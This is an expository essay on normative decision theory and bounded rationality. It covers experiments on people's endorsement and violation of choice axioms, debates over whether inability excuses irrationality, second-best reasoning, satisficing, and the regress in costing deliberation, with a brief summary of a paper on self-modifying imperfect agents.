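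Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, suspected that the absurd rules had made the sensible ones look better than they would have on their own. They left them out and called the remaining rules "choice assistants" instead of "decision rules". They also displayed the gambles in a way that could bring out a reason for breaking a rule. In one of their problems, for example, the payoffs in euros depend on which of four events happens:

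| | Event 1 (18%) | Event 2 (20%) | Event 3 (42%) | Event 4 (20%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First gamble | 0 | 30 | 9 | 0 |
| Second gamble | 9 | 9 | 0 | 30 |

Both gambles have a 20% chance of paying €30. The first also has a 42% chance of paying €9 and a 38% chance of paying nothing, while the second has a 38% chance of paying €9 and a 42% chance of paying nothing. The first gamble therefore stochastically dominates the second. But if someone picks the first and event 4 happens, she gets nothing and knows that she could have had €30 with the second. She may prefer the second gamble to avoid that regret.

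The 237 University of Bonn subjects in the main analysis asked for the rules 61% of the time on average. They asked for stochastic dominance 83% of the time but for branch independence only 40% of the time. As in Ohio, those who asked for a rule broke it about as often as those who didn't (41% and 39%). At the end, everyone could revise any of their answers, including those that didn't conflict with a rule. Herweg and colleagues call a violation intentional if the person didn't want the rule and still broke it after the chance to revise, and a mistake if the person wanted the rule and corrected her gambles. Of the violations that fell clearly into one category, about 70% were intentional. Mistakes were about as common as intentional violations only for stochastic dominance.

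It is hard to tell how much of this difference is due to the wording, because Herweg and colleagues changed the names of the rules, the diagrams, the gambles and the way people revised their answers all at once. They also used a different consistency rule, which requires people to treat two descriptions of the same gamble alike. A low endorsement rate need not mean that people reject a rule, because someone who accepts it may still prefer to make her own choices.

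The word "intentional" is also slightly too strong. A person who doesn't understand a rule will decline it and go on breaking it, just like a person who understands it and disagrees. Bayle and colleagues face the same difficulty. They suggest that people violate independence because they reject the axiom, but also that people may fail to recognise violations of complicated rules, which include independence. Counting revisions cannot distinguish between these explanations.

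The evidence that people accept a rule but break it by mistake is strongest for transitivity and independence of irrelevant alternatives, though most of the clear violations of transitivity at Bonn were intentional. Many people accept stochastic dominance under both wordings, yet more than half the subjects in each experiment violated it, probably because dominance is hard to spot in a table of payoffs. Some people seem to break the independence axiom by mistake, while others seem to reject it.

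### Ability and understanding

Slovic and Tversky suggested that if a principle is sound, the people who understand it best should be the most willing to accept it. The psychologists Keith Stanovich and Richard West developed this idea in a series of studies around 2000. They gave American students a range of reasoning problems and compared their answers with their scores on the SAT, a university entrance test.

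Students with higher scores were better at judging whether an unbelievable conclusion followed from its premises, and more likely to prefer statistics to a vivid anecdote. The correlations were moderate, mostly between 0.3 and 0.5. Some errors, however, had little relation to ability. In a 2008 paper, Stanovich and West reported that able students were about as likely as others to let an arbitrary number influence their estimates, or to respond to the wording of a problem when they saw only one version of it. On some probability problems, the students who gave the supposedly correct answer had slightly lower scores.

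Independence does not do especially well by this test. Nielsen and Rehbeck's online experiment scored people on puzzles in which a tempting answer is wrong. Among people who had broken independence, those with below-average scores changed their gambles to fit it in 36% of cases and gave it up in 17%. Those with above-average scores did each about equally often (27% and 30%). But people who understood the instructions better were more likely to ask for independence in the first place. The higher scorers may have seen a reason to reject the axiom, or they may have been more confident in their original choices.

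Changing how a problem is presented can reveal another kind of failure. Suppose that 1% of the women who attend a screening have breast cancer. The test is positive for 80% of those with cancer and for 9.6% of those without. If a woman tests positive, how likely is it that she has cancer? The laws of probability give

(0.01 × 0.80) / (0.01 × 0.80 + 0.99 × 0.096) ≈ 0.078,

or just under 8%, but many people give an answer closer to 80%.

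The same information is easier to use as natural frequencies, which are counts of people in a single group. Of 1,000 women, 10 have cancer, and 8 of these test positive. Of the 990 without cancer, about 95 test positive. So 8 of the 103 women who test positive have cancer. This is easier because the counts already reflect how rare the disease is, which leaves the reader less multiplication to do.

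In 1995, Gerd Gigerenzer and Ulrich Hoffrage found that sixty students reasoned correctly in 16% of problems stated as probabilities and 46% of those stated as natural frequencies. In a 2017 meta-analysis of 35 articles, Michelle McDowell and Perke Jacobs found lower figures but a similar improvement, from about 4% with probabilities to about 24% with natural frequencies.

Many of these people got the answer right when the problem was presented in natural frequencies. They didn't have to be persuaded that a positive test should be weighed against the rarity of the disease, so they had not been rejecting that rule. But about three quarters still failed with natural frequencies, and a change of format would not change the mind of someone who, like Allais, has a reason to disagree with a rule.

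### What can such data show about norms?

The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen argued in *Can Human Irrationality Be Experimentally Demonstrated?* (1981) that no experiment could show people to be incompetent reasoners. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A rule of reasoning has no authority except that it systematises people's considered intuitions about which inferences are good.
2. A psychological theory of people's competence, meaning their underlying ability to reason, has to account for the same intuitions.
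3. The correct norms and the theory of competence therefore agree.
4. So when people break a correct norm, the fault lies in their performance and not in their competence.

Cohen compares reasoning to language. Speakers who are tired or distracted utter ungrammatical sentences, but it makes no sense to say that all the native speakers of a language have its grammar wrong. He thinks that when an experiment seems to show irrationality, either the subjects had a passing illusion or a gap in their education, or the experimenter misapplied a norm or chose the wrong one. If he is right, the same theory prescribes how people should reason and describes how the mechanism of reasoning works, but only when nothing interferes with it.

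Stephen Stich and Richard Nisbett had already attacked the first premise in 1980. The gambler's fallacy is the belief that after a long run of red, black is due. Some people still endorse it after thinking it over, and Stich and Nisbett found it defended in a nineteenth-century logic textbook. If a rule's authority came only from considered intuitions, the gambler's fallacy would be a good rule for these people. Cohen can answer that they also have intuitions about independent events that conflict with the fallacy, and that they would give it up if they thought harder. But "thought harder" then has to mean more than reflecting until one is satisfied, because whoever wrote the textbook presumably was satisfied.

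The Allais experiments raise a related problem, because after reflection some people side with Savage and others with Allais. Their considered intuitions therefore do not seem to support a single norm. Cohen could accept that there are several competences, each with its own norms, but then Savage and Allais would both be right, which neither of them believed.

Stanovich and West object to the last step because the same people tend to do well on many tasks. If errors were only passing lapses, someone who made one error would be no more likely than anyone else to make another on a different task, so some errors must have a more lasting cause. Cohen allowed for differences in intelligence and education, but if these count as interference with a flawless competence, it is hard to see what evidence could show that the competence is flawed.

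Shira Elqayam and Jonathan Evans argue more broadly, in *Subtracting "Ought" from "Is"* (2011), that psychologists often infer what people ought to do from what they do, and that the temptation is greatest when several norms compete. For example, in a well-known task, people see four cards showing E, K, 4 and 7, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. They must say which cards to turn over to test the rule "if there is a vowel on one side, there is an even number on the other". By standard logic the answer is E and 7, since only a vowel paired with an odd number breaks the rule. Most people choose E and 4. Mike Oaksford and Nick Chater argue that this is a good choice if cards are judged by how much information they can be expected to provide. Stanovich and West point out that the most able students tend to choose E and 7.

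Elqayam and Evans say that neither most people's choice of E and 4 nor able people's choice of E and 7 can settle which standard is right. They would like psychologists to describe people's competence in reasoning without evaluating it, as linguists do with speech. Their criticism also applies to Cohen, who equates the norm with that competence.

In a published reply, Stanovich argues that the comparison with linguistics is poor and that normative models remain useful. This seems right where people have goals of their own. Speaking a dialect does a person no harm, but a doctor who takes a positive test to mean an 80% chance of cancer will frighten patients and may operate on healthy ones. To say that the doctor has made an error, we need a standard for judging the doctor's reasoning as well as a description of it. The need for a standard does not settle where it comes from. Jonathan Baron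 thinks philosophical argument should decide that, not experiments.

Mongin recommends an approach that Elqayam and Evans would presumably reject. Following a hint in Allais, he proposes using people's reflective judgements to identify which subjects are rational, and then seeing which decision rules those subjects endorse. He thinks their endorsement gives a rule some normative support. This inference requires the premise that one ought to follow the rules that rational people endorse, which no experiment can establish. Many people would accept the premise in some form, since we give weight to the considered opinion of people who have understood a question. But this treats endorsement as evidence that a norm is correct, like expert opinion, and not as what makes it correct. The experimenter also needs a test of who is rational that does not already assume Savage's axiom or its denial.

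If someone says she wants to follow a rule, breaks it, and changes her choice when she sees the conflict, she has made a mistake by her own standards, whether or not the rule binds anyone else. Nielsen and Rehbeck use "mistake" in roughly this sense. Such a mistake justifies an adviser in helping her to follow the rule, but it does not justify correcting someone who understands independence and still prefers A and D. An adviser who claimed that this second person was also wrong would have to defend Savage's argument about the tickets on its merits.

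## Does inability release an agent from a requirement of rationality?

Someone who still prefers A and D after hearing Savage's argument has a reason for breaking the independence axiom. But someone who gives a credence of 0.5 to a tautology too long for her to check may fully accept the laws of probability and break them only because she can't do better. It seems harsh to call this a failure of rationality, and some philosophers deny that it is one.

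### The argument from "ought implies can"

The principle that "ought" implies "can" holds that an agent ought to do something only if it can do it. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a ten-ton truck has pinned Abe to the ground while Beth looks on. Most people would deny that Beth ought to lift the truck, because she can't, though perhaps she ought to phone for help. The same principle yields an argument about coherence:

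1. A finite agent ought to have coherent credences only if it can have them.
2. No finite agent can have coherent credences.
3. So it is not true that finite agents ought to have coherent credences.

The second premise needs a qualification, because coherence is easy for an agent that is never uncertain. A finite agent can't always stay coherent while giving its evidence the proper weight. That is enough for the argument, since nobody thinks an agent ought to become dogmatic just to avoid incoherence.

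The conclusion also leaves some requirements in place. Beth still ought to phone for help. Similarly, an agent that can't be coherent about everything may still be required to correct credences of 0.6 in rain and 0.6 in no rain, which it can easily do.

The argument depends on what "can" means, and there are at least three candidates:

- **Logical.** An agent can do anything that involves no contradiction.
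- **Psychological.** An agent can do anything that a mind of its kind could do, perhaps after training.
- **Here and now.** An agent can do what it would succeed in doing if it tried at this moment.

In ordinary speech, people switch freely between such senses of "can". Carr (2021), in *Why Ideal Epistemology?*, points out that a person may truly say she can grasp her ankles from a standing backbend, because her skeleton allows it and she would only need to stretch for a few years. She may also truly say that she can't, because she would fall on her face if she tried now.

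| | Logical | Psychological | Here and now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct credences of 0.6 and 0.6 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Follow a proof that takes a month to learn | Yes | Yes | No |
| Be certain of every tautology | Yes | No | No |

In the logical sense, the second premise seems false, because there is no obvious contradiction in an agent that is certain of every tautology. In the here-and-now sense, the first premise excuses too much. Carr mentions people with somatoparaphrenia, the delusion that one of their limbs belongs to someone else. When someone shows them proof that the limb is theirs, they invent elaborate stories about its owner. They can't believe the truth at that moment, but they seem clearly irrational.

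The argument therefore needs something like the psychological sense. The philosopher Paul Thagard used that sense in 1982 when he wrote that principles of reasoning should not demand more than "the general psychological abilities of human beings".

### Which limits are excuses?

Even the psychological sense may excuse too much. Suppose human minds are built so that people can't help committing the gambler's fallacy. By the principle, they would not be required to avoid it, and committing it would not be a failure of rationality. If every human weakness were excused in this way, people would count as rational whatever psychologists discovered about them.

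Stein (1996), in *Without Good Reason*, concludes that whether people are rational is an empirical question that conceptual analysis cannot answer. His earlier *Rationality and reflective equilibrium* (1994) examines Cohen's argument that the norms of reasoning and people's ability to reason can't diverge, and finds it appealing but unsuccessful. Someone who agrees with Stein can still accept that "ought" implies "can", but needs to distinguish the limits that excuse an agent from those that count against it.

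According to Carr, philosophers who study standards for ordinary people usually treat slow thinking and poor memory as excuses, but not bias, delusion or an inflated opinion of one's own driving. She has trouble finding a principle behind this division. Many biases are as universal as forgetting, and practice can improve memory and skill in logic as well as reduce bias. The division also doesn't depend on what each individual is able to do. A billionaire ought to give more to charity than other people because she can, but nobody thinks a conspiracy theorist reasons well just because he can't reason any better.

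Carr concludes that the line between the two kinds of limit depends on convention, on what the speaker has in mind, or on both. She doesn't deny that the two kinds differ. But if she is right, facts about what people can do don't determine a standard by themselves, because somebody has to decide which of those facts to count.

### Methods and results

A more modest position concerns only how agents reach their decisions. In *Two Paradoxes of Bounded Rationality*, Thorstad (2022) says that rationality cannot require people to use decision-making strategies beyond their abilities. He cites Dagum and Luby's result that even approximate credences can be too hard to compute.

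This leaves open whether an agent can be required to reach a certain result. Thorstad imagines someone who needs a hotel room for a conference and books the first one she finds that costs under $150, is within five miles, has three stars and offers breakfast. This is often a sensible way to choose, but she may reject an excellent $100 room six miles away and book a barely adequate one for just under $150. If someone pointed this out, she would probably want to change her booking.

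It seems natural to say that her method was reasonable given her limits, but that she still had more reason to book the other room. An agent that can't compare every hotel can therefore still use expected utility theory to judge its choice afterwards, as the third party did in Thoma's example of the boat.

### Standards that nobody meets

People often judge performances by standards that the performer can't meet. The philosophers Richard Feldman and Earl Conee argued in 1985 that standards for belief are sometimes like this. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy develops one of their examples, in which Belinda has overwhelming evidence that her son is guilty of a crime but finds it so disturbing that she can't assess it. Even so, her evidence supports believing that he is guilty, and other people may say that she ought to believe it.

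David Christensen defended coherence as an ideal of this kind in *Putting Logic in Its Place* (2004). People can be evaluated against such an ideal even if they shouldn't try to reach it, as with a perfect score in an exam. Suppose an exam has 100 questions and nobody can answer more than 60 in the time allowed. The perfect score is still 100, and a candidate with 50 right answers has done better than one with 40. But "answer all 100 questions" would be bad advice, because anyone who followed it would rush and make more mistakes.

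Carr goes further and holds that ideal norms apply to real people, who fail to satisfy them. She relies on the linguist Angelika Kratzer's theory of "ought", on which someone ought to do the best thing possible given the circumstances. A speaker therefore needs a ranking of possibilities and a set of facts to hold fixed. Suppose Kerry's library books are due at six, and at twenty to six she is an hour away. She still ought to return them by six, but given where she is, she ought to return them tomorrow and pay the fine. Both statements can be true, because only the second holds her location fixed.

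Similarly, Carr says that a person ought never to lose any of her evidence, but that if she has forgotten some, her credences ought to fit what she remembers. Only the second claim holds any of her mental limits fixed. On this account, the woman with the long tautology falls short of the ideal but may still believe exactly what she ought to, given her limits.

Someone who thinks that "ought" implies "can" could reply that the first statement only describes the top of a ranking and isn't a requirement. The disagreement then seems to be largely about the word "requirement", since both sides agree that coherence is better than incoherence and that some people can't be coherent.

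A more practical objection is that people don't need to know the best option to compare two others, just as a hiker can tell which of two mountains is higher without knowing which is the highest in the world. Amartya Sen made this point about political philosophy.

Carr replies that the rest of the ranking, unlike the top, depends on convention. In one example, a thinker called Fictional Lagrange jumps directly from the axioms of arithmetic to the theorem that every whole number is the sum of four squares. The theorem does follow from the axioms, so an ideal thinker could make the same leap, but most people would call Fictional Lagrange's leap a lucky guess and think it irrational. Carr suggests that people approve of only a few simple rules of inference because they need shared rules to trust what others tell them, and that a different small set might have served just as well.

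### Measuring the distance

If ideal theory is to do more than classify everyone as irrational, it needs a way to measure degrees of irrationality. The laws of probability don't provide one, because credences of 0.6 in rain and 0.6 in no rain violate them, and so do credences of 0.55 in each, with no distinction between the two cases. In *Unsettled Thoughts* (2019), Julia Staffel proposes measuring how far an agent's credences are from coherent ones.

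In this example, the nearest coherent credences are 0.5 and 0.5 in both cases. The two agents can be compared by adding up the changes each would have to make, by calculating how much a bookmaker could take from each with one-dollar tickets, or by using the Brier score, which measures inaccuracy. The Brier score gives a true proposition the value 1 and a false one the value 0, and adds up the squares of the gaps between these values and the agent's credences. If it rains, the agent with credences of 0.6 and 0.6 has a score of 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52, and the score is the same if it doesn't.

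| Credences in rain and no rain | Total change needed | Sure loss | Brier score, rain or not |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 0.6 | 0.2 | 20 cents | 0.52 |
| 0.55 and 0.55 | 0.1 | 10 cents | 0.505 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0 | None | 0.5 |

So an agent that can't reach coherence still gains by coming closer to it in this way. It loses less to the bookmaker, and its credences are more accurate however things turn out.

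But becoming less incoherent doesn't always help. If the first agent moved to 0.9 in rain and 0.15 in no rain, it would be only 0.05 away from coherence. But if it didn't rain, the agent's Brier score would be 0.9² + 0.85² = 1.5325, almost three times as bad as before. A move straight towards the nearest coherent credences always reduces the Brier score, but a move in another direction may not.

Different measures of incoherence can also rank the same agents differently. Suppose that one agent's credences in a proposition and its negation add up to 1.2, and another agent has five such pairs that each add up to 1.05. The total change needed to make every pair add up to 1 is 0.2 for the first agent and 0.25 for the second, so the second seems more incoherent. But if we square each change before adding, the total is 2 × 0.1² = 0.02 for the first agent and 10 × 0.025² = 0.00625 for the second,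 so the first seems more incoherent. The laws of probability don't determine whether one large fault is worse than several small ones.

### The theorem of the second best

A theorem from economics gives a more general reason to doubt that agents should always try to come closer to the ideal. Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster published it in 1956, and it concerns economies that fall short of the best possible outcome. Reaching that outcome requires several conditions to hold at once, for example that the price of each good equals the cost of producing one more unit. If one condition can't hold, meeting all the others may not be the best policy. Suppose that a monopolist overcharges for coal and nobody can stop it. If gas sells at cost, people will burn too much gas and too little coal. A tax on gas could improve matters, although it breaks a second condition.

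In the mathematical version, the aim is to choose quantities x₁, …, xₙ that maximise a value F while a limit on resources, Φ(x₁, …, xₙ) = 0, holds. Write Fᵢ for the value of a little more of good i, and Φᵢ for the resources it uses. At the best point,

Fᵢ/Fₙ = Φᵢ/Φₙ for every good i.

Lipsey and Lancaster then add the constraint that F₁/Fₙ = k × Φ₁/Φₙ, where k is not 1, so that the condition for good 1 fails. The best remaining point does not, in general, satisfy the other conditions either. The exceptions are mainly cases where the goods are largely unrelated.

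The same thing can happen when a person has several faults. Suppose a man always thinks a job will take half as long as it does, and habitually doubles his estimates. For a four-hour job, he estimates two hours and sets aside four. An ideal planner would neither underestimate the job nor double the estimate. But if the man can't get rid of his optimism, he should keep doubling his estimates, because otherwise he would set aside only two hours.

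An agent who cannot meet every condition of rationality should sometimes give up coherence. Suppose the evidence supports a credence of 0.3 in rain and 0.7 in no rain, but a fear of storms keeps a woman's credence in rain at 0.6. She can still choose her credence in no rain. Choosing 0.4 would make her credences coherent, but only 0.7 would match the evidence, even though her credences would then add up to 1.3.

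Carr describes a principle, satisfied by measures like Staffel's, on which one set of credences is better than another if each of its credences is at least as close to the ideal as its counterpart and some are closer. By this principle, 0.6 and 0.7 are better than 0.6 and 0.4, although only the second pair is coherent. If an agent chose 0.7, a bookmaker could take 30 cents from her for certain, but if she chose 0.4, it would mislead her whenever she relied on it. Carr denies that the second-best state must be the one closest to the best. A fictional Lagrange, for example, comes closer to the ideal by believing one more theorem, but becomes less rational by ordinary standards.

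### Professor Procrastinate

Problems of the second best also arise when the agent could do the best thing but won't. The standard example is Professor Procrastinate, from Jackson and Pargetter's *Oughts, options, and actualism* (1986). An editor has invited him to review a book. In Chung's version, from *On the Dynamics of Professor Procrastinate* (2019), he is the best person for the job, and the best outcome is that he accepts and writes the review. But if he accepted, he would keep putting it off and never write it, which would be the worst outcome because the book would get no review. Suppose that accepting and writing is worth 10, declining is worth 5, and accepting and never writing is worth 0.

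Possibilists say that he ought to accept, because accepting is part of the best course of action open to him. Actualists say that he ought to decline, because the outcome would actually be better if he declined (5) than if he accepted (0). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* describes the dispute as being about whether facts about how an agent would freely act help determine its obligations.

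Jackson and Pargetter are actualists, but they also think that Procrastinate ought to accept *and write*, since that is worth 10 and he can do it. He can't both decline and accept, so actualism seems to give him obligations that he can't fulfil together. Yet they say that no ethical theory should make it impossible to do everything one ought. *Chancy Decisions and Actualist Obligations* (2009) quotes their reply that he ought to decline only because he would not write the review if he accepted. If he did accept and write it, it would no longer be true that he ought to decline. So he can act in a way that leaves none of his obligations unfulfilled.

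To give this reply, actualists have to deny that a person who ought to do two things together ought to do each of them. On their view, Procrastinate ought to accept and write, but ought not to accept. Possibilists can still infer that he ought to do each from the fact that he ought to do both, but if he took their advice to accept and then did not write, the outcome would be the worst one.

This disagreement does not involve inability, because Procrastinate can write the review. If an illness made it impossible for him to write, accepting and writing would not be an option, and both sides would tell him to decline.

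Carr's account of "ought" would allow both answers to be true. If a speaker holds fixed that Procrastinate won't write the review, then Procrastinate ought to decline, and otherwise he ought to accept and write it. But Procrastinate still has to answer the editor, so he needs to know which facts to hold fixed himself. One proposal is that he use probabilities. If his credence that he would write the review is p, accepting has an expected value of 10p, which is more than the 5 from declining only if p is above one half.

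### Planning around one's own failings

*Self-Prediction in Practical Reasoning* accepts that such predictions can matter but limits their use. Levi's thesis does not rule them out here, because writing the review is a later choice. White's main example is someone who ought, ideally, to phone her mother on Mother's Day and be kind to her. She knows from experience that she would probably say something cruel, so she sends an email instead. White thinks this can be the right decision.

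The philosopher Berislav Marušić would object that she is treating her own behaviour as if it were not up to her. White replies that she only denies that she can settle the matter now. If she phoned and was cruel, that would be her own choice and she would be responsible for it.

In other cases, the same reasoning looks like an excuse. White imagines that a friend confides a secret to Pierre, who is bad at keeping secrets. Pierre expects to reveal it sooner or later, so he reveals it now, when it will make him popular. If he is right about himself, this has a higher expected value than trying to stay silent. But he seems to be exploiting his weakness rather than coping with it.

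White explains the difference by dividing the reasons for choosing the second-best course over the worst into two groups. Some would also favour the second-best course over the best one. Pierre's wish to be popular is such a reason, and it was not strong enough to justify betraying his friend in the first place. Other reasons don't count against the best course. Sparing her mother's feelings is a reason to send the email rather than make a cruel phone call, but it is also a reason to make a kind one. Under what White calls an anti-opportunism constraint, a person may choose the second-best course only if reasons of this other kind are enough to justify it.

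The constraint can change what Procrastinate ought to do. Suppose that the 5 for declining consists of 3 because somebody else will review the book and 2 because he could then earn a fee elsewhere. If p is 0.4, accepting is worth 4, so the simple calculation tells him to decline. But the fee is also a reason against accepting and writing the review, so White's constraint excludes it. The other reason is worth only 3, so he ought to accept. (This assumes that the values of reasons simply add up, which White doesn't claim.)

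Following the constraint therefore has a lower expected value in this case. White thinks an agent's attitude towards its own faults matters as well as the outcome. Someone who cares only about outcomes will probably not be convinced, and White admits that the constraint would be trivial if all reasons came from a single value, such as total happiness.

White is less sure about a further limit. Patty is trying to give up smoking but keeps a nearly full packet of cigarettes, because she will probably start again and would then save $10. Her thrift doesn't conflict with giving up, so the constraint allows it, but keeping the packet makes her more likely to fail. Expected value may be enough to explain why keeping it is wrong. If throwing the packet away made her one percentage point more likely to succeed, it would be worth doing whenever giving up was worth more than $1,000 to her. Even apart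 from such calculations, he is inclined to say that she should give priority to improving her chances.

### When it is harmful to be able to change oneself

Patty would like to change her own habits, but in some models the ability to do so can harm an imperfect agent. Tom Everitt and colleagues proved in 2016 that the option to modify itself does not harm a perfectly rational agent, provided that the agent foresees the consequences and judges them by its present goals. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, who are concerned with future AI systems, show in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (2020) that this result doesn't extend to an agent that makes small errors in choosing.

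In their model, the agent gets a utility between 0 and 1 at each step and gives less weight to later steps. Each step counts γ times as much as the one before, where γ is less than 1, so the future is worth at most 1/(1 − γ). The agent is imperfect because it may choose an act whose value falls short of the best by up to ε. After t steps in which it could modify itself, the most that it can have lost is, up to a constant factor,

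min(ε/γᵗ⁻¹, 1/(1 − γ)).

This loss grows exponentially because the agent discounts the future. A loss of L that begins at step t counts as only γᵗ⁻¹L at the first step. If this is less than ε, the agent may accept a change to itself that will cause the loss. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, the formula gives:

| Step | Largest possible loss, out of 10 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 |
| 23 | 0.10 |
| 45 | 1.03 |
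| 67 | 10 |

An agent that has slightly wrong goals, but always chooses perfectly according to them, is in less danger. With the same numbers, it loses at most about 0.2, however long it runs, because it never makes a change that looks worse to it. An agent with slightly wrong beliefs about the world also has a limit on its loss, though the figures differ.

These are worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues don't claim that every imperfect agent would do so badly. They also assume that the agent can change itself in any way and that nobody else corrects it. But the result is a clear case in which an imperfect agent should not copy an ideal one, because it may do better without the option to modify itself, which the ideal agent can safely keep.

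### Which part of the agent is imperfect?

To say how far an agent is from the ideal, we have to know its credences and preferences. In *The Parts of an Imperfect Agent*, Aronowitz argues that behaviour may not settle what these are. In her example, someone choosing between Xi'an noodles and eggplant leans slightly towards the eggplant. Then she notices that the menu also has Lanzhou noodles, which she likes less than Xi'an noodles, and finds herself drifting towards the Xi'an noodles. She seems to violate the independence of irrelevant alternatives, because an option she doesn't want has changed her choice between the other two.

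In a model by Andrew Howes and colleagues, this looks rational. They suppose that she has fixed preferences but observes them imperfectly, so she must estimate how much she likes each dish. If a dish's value to her is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100, a dish she knows nothing else about has an expected value of 50. A dish she knows is better than one other such dish has an expected value of about 67. The Lanzhou noodles therefore give her evidence about how much she likes the Xi'an noodles. Her preferences obey the rule, and she makes sensible use of what she can find out about them.

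Aronowitz adapts a second account from Thomas Icard, who takes credences to be dispositions to produce samples. He compares them to a Galton box, in which balls fall through rows of pegs and pile up in a bell-shaped curve, although nothing in the box represents the curve. If preferences are like this too, the woman's preferences are just her dispositions to favour one dish or the other, with no fixed ranking behind her wavering choices, and these dispositions may change with the menu.

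The two accounts use the same mathematics and predict the same choices. Aronowitz thinks that almost every theory of approximate rationality has a rival like this, which fits the same evidence but divides the agent into different parts. She argues that we cannot settle the choice simply by preferring whichever account makes the agent more rational.

The accounts also differ on what the woman is unable to do. On the first account, she has a settled preference between the noodles and the eggplant but can't reliably find out what it is, while on the second she has no settled preference to find.

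## Can the standard be set by what the agent's machinery can do?

On either account of the noodles, the woman makes sensible use of the mind she has. This suggests a standard that takes an agent's limits as given, instead of ignoring them and then excusing the agent for falling short. Herbert Simon proposed such a standard in the 1950s. Statisticians, computer scientists and psychologists have since offered more exact standards, under which the right way to decide depends on the agent's machinery.

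### Satisficing

Economists assumed a chooser with clear knowledge of its options, a stable ranking of the outcomes, and the skill to calculate which option ranks highest. Simon, in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), wanted a chooser whose calculations a real organism could perform. He pointed out that an organism's own limits, such as its top speed and computing capacity, can be as fixed as its surroundings and restrict what it can do in the same way. Part of what theorists call the environment may therefore lie inside the organism.

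Simon's main simplification was to sort outcomes into satisfactory and unsatisfactory ones. Someone selling a house might decide that $15,000 is acceptable and sell to the first buyer who offers that much. Simon called this strategy satisficing and the threshold the seller's aspiration level. A seller who finds both $16,000 and $25,000 satisfactory would still prefer $25,000, but Simon argues that sellers often have to accept or reject each offer before the next one arrives, so they never get to compare the two.

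A well-chosen threshold can even be the best possible policy. Suppose each offer is equally likely to be anywhere from $10,000 to $20,000, and waiting for another one costs $1,250. If the seller has an offer of $15,000, there is an even chance that the next will be higher, in which case it will be $2,500 higher on average. Waiting therefore gains her an average of 0.5 × $2,500 = $1,250, exactly what it costs. She should accept anything above $15,000 and reject anything below. If waiting cost only $200, the right threshold would be $18,000. But somebody has to know how the offers vary and do the calculation to find these thresholds, while Simon's seller only needs a number to compare each offer with.

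Simon also tried the idea on chess. He estimated that eight moves by each player can unfold in about 10²⁴ ways. In each of two positions he examined, he cut this to fewer than 100 lines of play by looking only for a move that leads to a clearly won position and then checking Black's possible replies. The method works only if a player can recognise enough of the winning positions as winning.

Satisficing doesn't specify where the threshold should be. The economist Reinhard Selten later proposed that people raise or lower their thresholds according to what turns out to be feasible. This explains how thresholds move, but doesn't show whether they end up in the right place. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Simon at first saw satisficing as an inferior method for people who "have not the wits to maximize".

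In the essay *From Substantive to Procedural Rationality* (1976), he later separated the rationality of a choice from that of the procedure behind it. A choice is substantively rational if it suits the agent's goals in the circumstances, and procedurally rational if it results from appropriate deliberation. If the walker tosses a coin to decide whether to take the umbrella, and happens to take it when she should, her choice is substantively but not procedurally rational. If a chess player searches sensibly for ten minutes and misses a hidden win, his choice is procedurally but not substantively rational. To apply this distinction, we need to know what deliberation is appropriate, including when the chess player should have stopped searching.

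### The cost of thinking

The statistician I. J. Good gave a natural answer, which is to take the time and effort of thinking into account. He observed in 1952 that the rules of rational behaviour themselves take time and effort to follow. In 1971 he called maximising expected utility "type I" rationality, and maximising it after subtracting the disutility of deliberation "type II" rationality.

Suppose that after t steps of thought a decision is worth 10 × (1 − 0.5ᵗ), and that each step costs 1.

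| Steps of thought | Value of the decision | Cost of thinking | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| 2 | 7.5 | 2 | 5.5 |
| 3 | 8.75 | 3 | 5.75 |
| 4 | 9.375 | 4 | 5.375 |

Three steps are best. The third adds 1.25 to the value of the decision, which is more than the agent loses by taking it, but the fourth would add only 0.625, which is less. An agent with type II rationality therefore stops after three steps and accepts a decision worth 8.75. This standard doesn't count stopping there as a mistake, even though more steps would bring the value closer to 10.

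But working out that three steps are best also takes thought. If that lowers the agent's net value by 0.5, it gets 5.25. An agent that always stops after two steps, without asking whether it should, gets 5.5. So the agent should apparently first calculate whether it's worth calculating how long to think, but that takes effort too, and so on. In 1967, Savage asked whether the theory could allow for the effort of thinking or whether this would "entail paradox". He said he was inclined to believe it would, but couldn't prove it.

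Ortega, Braun and colleagues (2015), in *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, state the regress formally. An agent that cannot find the policy π with the highest utility U(π) might instead maximise U(π) − C(π), where C(π) is a penalty for the effort of evaluating the policy. But maximising this difference, U′(π), again assumes an agent without limits, and the new problem is usually harder than the original.

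### Does the regress end?

Lipman (1991), in *How to Decide How to Decide How to*, argues that the regress is harmless for economists who want to model such agents. In his example, an agent chooses between $100 and a bet that pays nothing if a given 500-digit number is prime and $200 if it isn't. The agent can see the number, so in one sense it has all the information it needs, but it hasn't worked out whether the number is prime.

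Suppose the agent's credence that the number is prime is 0.5. Both options are then worth $100. If it knew the answer, it could always take the better option, which would be worth 0.5 × $100 + 0.5 × $200 = $150 on average, so it should be willing to pay up to $50 for the answer. But it may not know how long the calculation will take or whether its calculator can handle the number. It could buy a book of algorithms to find out, but it may not know which one to buy.

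Lipman starts with the set of acts and adds every procedure the agent could use to choose among them. He then adds every procedure for choosing among those procedures, and so on. He is looking for a set O that is already complete, in the sense that

O = D(U(O)),

where U(O) is the agent's uncertainty about the options in O, and D gives the options it has for resolving that uncertainty. He proves that such a set always exists, although it may take more than the ordinary infinite sequence of stages to reach it. The agent doesn't have to go through any of these stages. They belong to the economist's work of describing the options as the agent sees them. Once the description is complete, Lipman thinks, we have to assume that the agent takes the option that seems best to it, because nothing else could explain its choice.

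This seems to answer Savage's worry about paradox, at least for a theory that predicts choices, but it helps much less with a theory that prescribes them. On Lipman's account, agents fall short only in what they perceive, and he allows those perceptions to be "totally inaccurate". An agent that is wrongly convinced that two steps of thought are best, and stops there, meets every requirement of his model. The model doesn't help an agent that wonders whether its impression is right.

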